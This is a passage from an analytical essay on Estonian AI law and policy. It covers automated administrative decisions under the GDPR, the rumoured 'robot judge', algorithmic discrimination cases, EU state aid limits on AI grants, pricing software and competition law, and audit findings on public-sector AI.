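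The University of Tartu's law faculty disagreed in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), a letter of 6 February. Mikiver, by then a visiting lecturer there, signed it with Paloma Krõõt Tupay, an associate professor of constitutional law. They argued that the more deeply a decision affects someone's rights, the more precisely parliament has to regulate how an authority makes it. The draft left the choice to each authority and did not distinguish between software that formats a document and software that determines its content. They also found no estimate of the cost of running the systems securely.

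Kerikmäe thought review on request was a weak safeguard, because a person has to understand an automatic decision before she can challenge it properly. He also worried that a fault in a program can recur in every similar case, whereas an official's mistake affects only one. This is a good argument for testing, but it does not rule out automation. Once someone finds the fault, the authority can correct it everywhere and look up the people affected, which is much harder with the scattered mistakes of a hundred officials.

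Their objection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is more specific. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. National law can make exceptions but must include suitable safeguards, which at least let the person speak to a human, give their view and contest the decision.

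The draft required authorities to tell people that they could contact an official directly. The University of Tartu's law faculty doubted that this would make it clear enough to people that they could have the decision reviewed. The faculty also asked whether the same safeguards could suit both a benefit payment and the withdrawal of a licence. The draft would have let authorities base automatic decisions on sensitive personal data if the person consented. But the GDPR's preamble says that consent to a public authority is unlikely to be freely given, because the two sides are so unequal.

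An authority cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR simply by having an official approve the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. But the article protects only individuals, so a company that receives an automatic order has to rely on Estonian administrative law.

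The government submitted the bill to parliament as 866 SE. A committee was preparing its second reading on 4 June 2026, according to the committee's minutes (Riigikogu, *PÕSK protokoll nr 171*, 2026). In 2026 Estonia also introduced a duty to consider automation when preparing laws. This could solve part of the problem, because parliament can replace an open-ended term with a threshold that a program can check. But a fixed threshold would leave less room to argue about what would be fair in a case that parliament did not foresee, and Pilving and Mikiver do not see vague legal language as a defect because it allows that argument.

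### The robot judge

Estonia's Ministry of Justice has denied that there was ever a project, or even an ambition, to develop an AI judge, although many people abroad believe that the country has already replaced some of its judges. In March 2019 the American magazine Wired reported that the ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, and his team to design a "robot judge". It would decide disputes over less than €7,000 from documents uploaded by the two sides, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. The ministry published its denial in February 2022 under the heading "Estonia does not develop AI Judge", but said that it was looking for steps in court procedure to automate.

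Estonia has a quick electronic procedure for small debts, called the payment order. A creditor fills in a form online, and the court sends the debtor a proposal to pay. If she neither pays nor objects by the deadline, usually 15 days, the court issues an order that a bailiff can enforce. If she objects, the creditor generally has to take the dispute to an ordinary court or drop the claim.

A program could handle most of these steps because nobody has to decide who is right. The court issues the order because the debtor did not object, without weighing evidence. In a dispute over a badly repaired roof, it would have to decide whom to believe and what counts as a reasonable repair. The payment order is like the pensioner's allowance in this respect, while the roof dispute is like the fish factory.

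### Discrimination

Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee cited foreign cases of automated assessments going wrong. One involved COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

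Both claims can be true. Suppose a program rates people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. In both groups, 80% of those rated high reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low. In the first group, 50 people are rated high and 10 of them do not reoffend. Those 10 are 20% of the 50 people in the group who do not reoffend. In the second group, only 20 people are rated high and 4 of them do not reoffend, which is about 6% of the 68 who do not. The ratings mean the same in both groups, but a person who does not reoffend is over three times as likely to be rated high in the first group as in the second.

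If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot make both measures equal across the groups. Someone therefore has to make another value judgement, about which kind of equality matters more, and a developer may do so without telling the court.

Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee also discussed SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data on people's work, debts, benefits, education and housing to identify likely fraudsters. The authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court did not have to find that the system had produced any wrong results. The state had not disclosed the risk indicators or how the model worked, so people could not tell how SyRI was using their data, and the court could not check whether it discriminated against poor people or migrants.

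The Tartu law faculty cited the SyRI judgment against Estonia's new draft. The judgment supports their point that a law has to be specific, but SyRI's main fault was its broad power to link data, and the Estonian draft's rule on automatic decisions does not itself grant that power. In their letter, the faculty also blamed SyRI for stopped benefits, children taken from their parents and suicides. These harms appear to come from a different Dutch affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud.

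In 2025 Kerikmäe returned to the subject with Joamets and Metin in a work on discrimination in automated decisions in Estonia. Removing sex or ethnicity from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because a program can infer much the same information from income or address. Its results can also distort the data it later learns from. If a program sends more police to one district, they will record more offences there, and the new figures will seem to confirm that the district is dangerous.

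Austria's employment service had a model that openly used such characteristics. According to Justiitsministeerium, it lowered the scores of women, disabled people and people over 30, and counted children against women but not against men. These scores may have been accurate, since employers do discriminate. Whether they harmed anyone depended on how the service used them. It could give a mother with a low score more help with finding work, or decide that helping her was a waste of money. Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund faces the same choice with its own prediction tool, OTT.

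## Data, public money and competition with larger powers

Rules on liability and automated decisions matter only if somebody builds and uses AI systems. Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee saw AI as much larger than e-government and therefore wanted strategy to come before legal standards, though they qualified this with "presumably".

When Estonia moved its services online, the state was mostly a customer. It bought software for its own offices, chose which registers to connect and could make the ID card compulsory. With AI, the state also wants Estonian companies to build products and sell them abroad, competing with American and Chinese firms that have far more money and data.

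A year earlier, in the 2019 essay, Kerikmäe and colleagues wrote that the development and use of AI would depend above all on a suitable legal framework. They expected countries with clear rules and effective supervision to attract investment.

The two positions partly concern different rules. A company selling a dosing program in Estonia needs to know who pays if the program injures a patient, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the country hopes to specialise in medicine or farm robots. But parliament can't sensibly decide how far developers may reuse health records, or how much public money companies should get, until it knows what it wants to achieve. The essay also wanted the state to promote AI development, so it did not treat law as sufficient. Still, "above all" is a strong claim and hard to reconcile with the order the article recommends.

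Estonia could not freely choose whether the law or its AI strategy came first. EU law on subsidies, competition and personal data was already in force when the government wrote its first AI strategy, and the strategy had to comply with it.

### Grants for companies

The Estonian government planned to spend at least €10 million on AI in 2019–2021. This figure covered only existing funding, and the work might need more. Much of the money was for research and training, including €1.5 million a year for three research groups.

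Estonia's AI Taskforce had asked for more support for companies. It saw a funding gap between a promising experiment and a product ready to sell, when costs are high and the project may still fail. For example, a team can build a chatbot and then find that it correctly interprets less than half of what customers write. The taskforce proposed up to €50,000 each for at least 40 pilot projects and up to €200,000 each for at least 20 products, with companies paying 30% of the cost. It also proposed up to ten grants of about €100,000 for ideas based on state databases.

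Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee wrote that no such funding was available to the private sector yet. According to the government's strategy, companies could already apply for pilots and products under two general schemes, but these were a poor substitute. One was a voucher of up to €20,000, which a company could spend at a research institution but not on an IT specialist. The other offered up to €200,000, but only to manufacturers, and its budget was €1 million, enough for five grants of that size. The grants for ideas based on state data still depended on a budget proposal due in March 2020.

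EU law restricts State aid to particular businesses if it could distort competition and trade between EU countries, and more money would not have removed these limits. Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee pointed out that the United States and China have no system as strict and centralised, although both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members can challenge one another's subsidies but do not need approval before granting them.

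The two authors also wrote that the EU allows support for companies only with the European Commission's prior approval. This overstates the rule, which has exemptions that could have covered the taskforce's grants.

Suppose a small company wants to build a program that finds defects in timber, at a cost of €280,000. The state would pay 70%, or €196,000, and the company €84,000. The simplest way to give the grant is as de minimis aid, which the EU considers too small to affect trade. In 2019 a company could receive up to €200,000 of this aid over three years, so the grant would be just under the limit. It would exceed the limit if the company had received a €20,000 voucher as de minimis aid the year before. Linked companies share one limit, so a grant to the parent company could also use it up. The limit has since risen to €300,000.

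The state could also use the block exemption, a list of types of aid that governments may grant without asking the Commission first. It lets the state pay 25% of the cost of turning existing knowledge into a new product, or 45% for a small company. The timber company would get €126,000 and have to find another €70,000 itself. If it worked with a university, the state's share could rise to 60%. The exemption allows the taskforce's rate of 70% for a small company only at an earlier stage of research.

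Under the block exemption, the company has to apply before it starts work, because the grant should have an incentive effect, meaning that it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done. A government also needs a reason to step in, usually a market failure, which means that private investors put too little money into something useful. The gap between experiment and product that the taskforce described may well be one. *The origins of supranational state aid legislations* (Pärn-Lee, 2020) discusses both ideas, as does *EU competition law goals and the digital economy* (Pärn-Lee, 2023), which also discusses digital markets and innovation.

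EU limits on state aid put Estonia at a disadvantage against the United States and China, but they also protect it from richer EU members. After the Commission loosened the rules in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany and France accounted for more than three quarters of the aid approved under the looser rules in 2022. Without any limits, richer members would probably outspend Estonia long before it could compete with China.

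### Software that sets prices

EU law also forbids competitors to fix prices. A cartel normally involves an agreement or at least some contact, so investigators look for emails and meetings. Pricing software can make such contact unnecessary.

The taskforce wrote that more than two thirds of businesses use automated systems to monitor competitors' prices. But the Commission's survey of online trade, published in 2017, found that about half of online retailers tracked competitors' prices, and that two thirds of those used software to do it. Such software often helps customers. *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law* (2025), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, gives the example of businesses using it to undercut competitors.

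Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and pay €1.40 a litre for fuel. If both charge €1.50, each sells 1,000 litres a day and earns €100. If both charge €1.60, drivers buy a little less, so each station sells 900 litres and earns €180. One owner could then cut the price to €1.55, take nearly all the customers and earn about €270 a day until the other reacted. But if both stations use software that matches the other's price within minutes, a cut wins almost no customers and lowers profits at both, so the price can stay at €1.60 even though the owners have never spoken.

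Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high by trial and error. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level and responded to any price cut with a temporary price war. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) describes evidence suggesting a similar effect at German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, which the researchers had to infer from price patterns.

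Treating an algorithm's acts as its owner's works well for damage but does not help with coordinated pricing. A court can treat each price as the station owner's own act, but an owner may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and react to them. The taskforce thought companies might count as coordinating simply because of how their algorithms worked, but the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled that they do.

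It came closest in the Eturas case (C-74/14), which Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee cited. In 2009 the operator of a Lithuanian online booking system sent travel agencies a message through the system, announcing a 3% limit on discounts, and changed the software to apply it. The court ruled in 2016 that judges could presume an agency that knew of the message had taken part in a cartel. The agency could rebut this, for example by showing that it had publicly objected, told the authorities or regularly given larger discounts.

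Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee concluded that even passive participation can make a company liable. This is right, but the company has to know what it is participating in. The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it, and a petrol station owner whose program has learned to keep prices high has received no message.

Software can also make older offences more effective. In 2018 the Commission fined four electronics manufacturers, including Asus and Philips, a total of €111 million for pressing online shops not to discount their products. The manufacturers used monitoring software to find the cheapest shops. Many other shops used programs that copied competitors' prices, so getting one shop to raise its price could raise prices elsewhere.

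A large company can also avoid competition by buying a rival while it is still small. In 2019, companies had to notify the Estonian Competition Authority of a merger only if their combined sales in Estonia exceeded €6 million and at least two of them each had sales of over €2 million there. A foreign technology group could therefore pay €50 million for an Estonian AI start-up with sales of €500,000 without telling the authority. The taskforce wanted such mergers to be open to inspection if they could seriously affect consumers or society. Estonia cannot refer them to the European Commission instead, because the Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that the Commission may not accept a merger case from a national authority that has no power to review it.

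The Estonian Competition Authority received 45 merger notifications in 2024, according to its *Proposals for Enhancing Competition Oversight*, but this figure does not include any important deals that were too small to require notification. Its *Strategy and priorities* lists digital markets and platforms among the authority's priorities for 2025.

EU countries had until February 2021 to give their competition authorities stronger powers to investigate and fine companies. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs told the European Commission that Estonia's amended law had entered into force on 6 July 2025, more than four years after the deadline. No Estonian strategy could give the country the Commission's power over the largest companies, and Estonia depends mainly on the Commission to act against them. In 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping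 service in search results.

### Using data again

Estonia's registers hold data that AI developers would like to use, but the GDPR limits how they can use it. Purpose limitation means that an organisation may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation means that it may use only the data it needs for the purpose.

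The taskforce read purpose limitation as a ban on using data for anything except its original purpose. But the GDPR allows further use for scientific research and statistics, with safeguards, and national law can permit some other uses.

X-Road fits these principles well, because an agency asks another register only for the data it needs for an agreed task. Training an AI system is harder to reconcile with them. Suppose a hospital wants a program that recognises early signs of diabetes. Doctors recorded the data to treat patients, but the developers want thousands of complete records, most of them from people without diabetes. Each record might have 200 items, and the developers can't tell in advance which ones will matter, so they will struggle to show that they need them all. One solution is to train a first version on a small sample without names, see which items improve the predictions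 and request only those for the full version.

The same problem arises once the program is ready for use. The National Audit Office of Estonia explains that health care providers can use patients' data only once treatment has begun, for example with a doctor's appointment. The program could therefore assess someone who has come to the doctor, but it would need a further legal basis to search the records for people who ought to come, and they may be the people it would help most.

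Kerikmäe and colleagues thought that the GDPR needed no additions for AI, since it applies whatever technology an organisation uses. Tupay, Ebers and colleagues (2021), in *Is European Data Protection Toxic for Innovative AI?*, were more worried. They found its wording on AI unclear and warned that its complexity could hold back innovation. But the GDPR leaves countries some room to regulate how public authorities process data, so Estonia can deal with part of the problem itself. Kerikmäe also took up the conflict with Kesa in 2020, in an article called *Artificial Intelligence and the GDPR: Inevitable Nemeses?*

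There is a good argument that these limits help AI in the long run. Invest in Estonia wrote that a digital society works only when people trust and use digital channels, and that Estonians' willingness to do so had helped the country gather its data. Patients who fear that other offices will read their medical records may tell their doctors less, which would make the records less useful for AI as well.

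The need for public trust does not justify every restriction on the use of data. A rule that stops a hospital from warning people about diabetes may not make them trust the state more. The government's 2019 strategy included a trial of a consent service, which would let people decide whether others could reuse their data. However, people who agree may differ from those who refuse, so a program trained only on the records of people who agree may work less well for everyone else.

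### What held AI back

The National Audit Office asked the 20 public bodies that had built AI applications what obstacles they had faced. Of these, 80% cited poor data quality, 65% funding and 60% a lack of technical knowledge. Fewer cited legal restrictions (50%), the same share as access to data. When the auditors asked why planned projects had never reached development, seven organisations mentioned a lack of money and skills, and only two mentioned sensitive data.

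These answers are evidence against the essay's claim that AI would depend above all on the legal framework, at least in the public sector. The figures may understate the law's importance, since the auditors found that bodies unsure of the data protection rules tend to abandon their plans. Training and advice could help these bodies without any change in the law.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Estonia's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023* expanded on the country's first AI strategy, and another followed for 2024–2026. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* came out in 2025. The survey does not show that Estonia lacked strategies either.

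Estonia had trouble carrying out its AI strategies. In 2019 the taskforce reported that free-text notes in health records were hindering AI projects, and the auditors described the same problem in 2025. The ministry was due to produce a plan for shared computing infrastructure by September 2023. The deadline was moved back a year in the next strategy, but the plan was still unfinished when the auditors completed their work in December 2024. Of the 48 bodies that answered the survey, 37 had no AI strategy or plan of their own.

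The AI budget did grow, to €60 million in the 2024–2026 strategy, compared with €243 million for digital government over the same period. Only €12 million of the AI money was for building applications, and the rest was for supporting work such as research, education and language technology. EU grants pay for much of the building but usually not for maintenance, so an agency can build an application and then be unable to keep it running. The auditors' findings support Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee on this point. Estonia needed an economic plan for after the grants ended, which better legal standards would not have provided.

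Companies can still get public money for AI in 2026, though some of the sums are small. *Grant for digitalisation roadmap of company* (2024), a regulation that the government amended in April 2026, provides up to €10,000 for a plan to digitalise a company's business and up to €35,000 for advice and development work based on that plan. AI is one of eleven types of technology that qualify. The state normally pays half the cost, either as de minimis aid or under the block exemption, but large companies can receive only de minimis aid. The grant could help a sawmill plan how to use a program that finds defects in timber, but it would cover only a small part of the €280,000 needed to build the program.

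Estonia's plan to register AI agents broadly followed the order that Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee recommended, because the political goal came before the draft law. But a better economic strategy would not have answered critics' objections to the plan's security and the short consultation.
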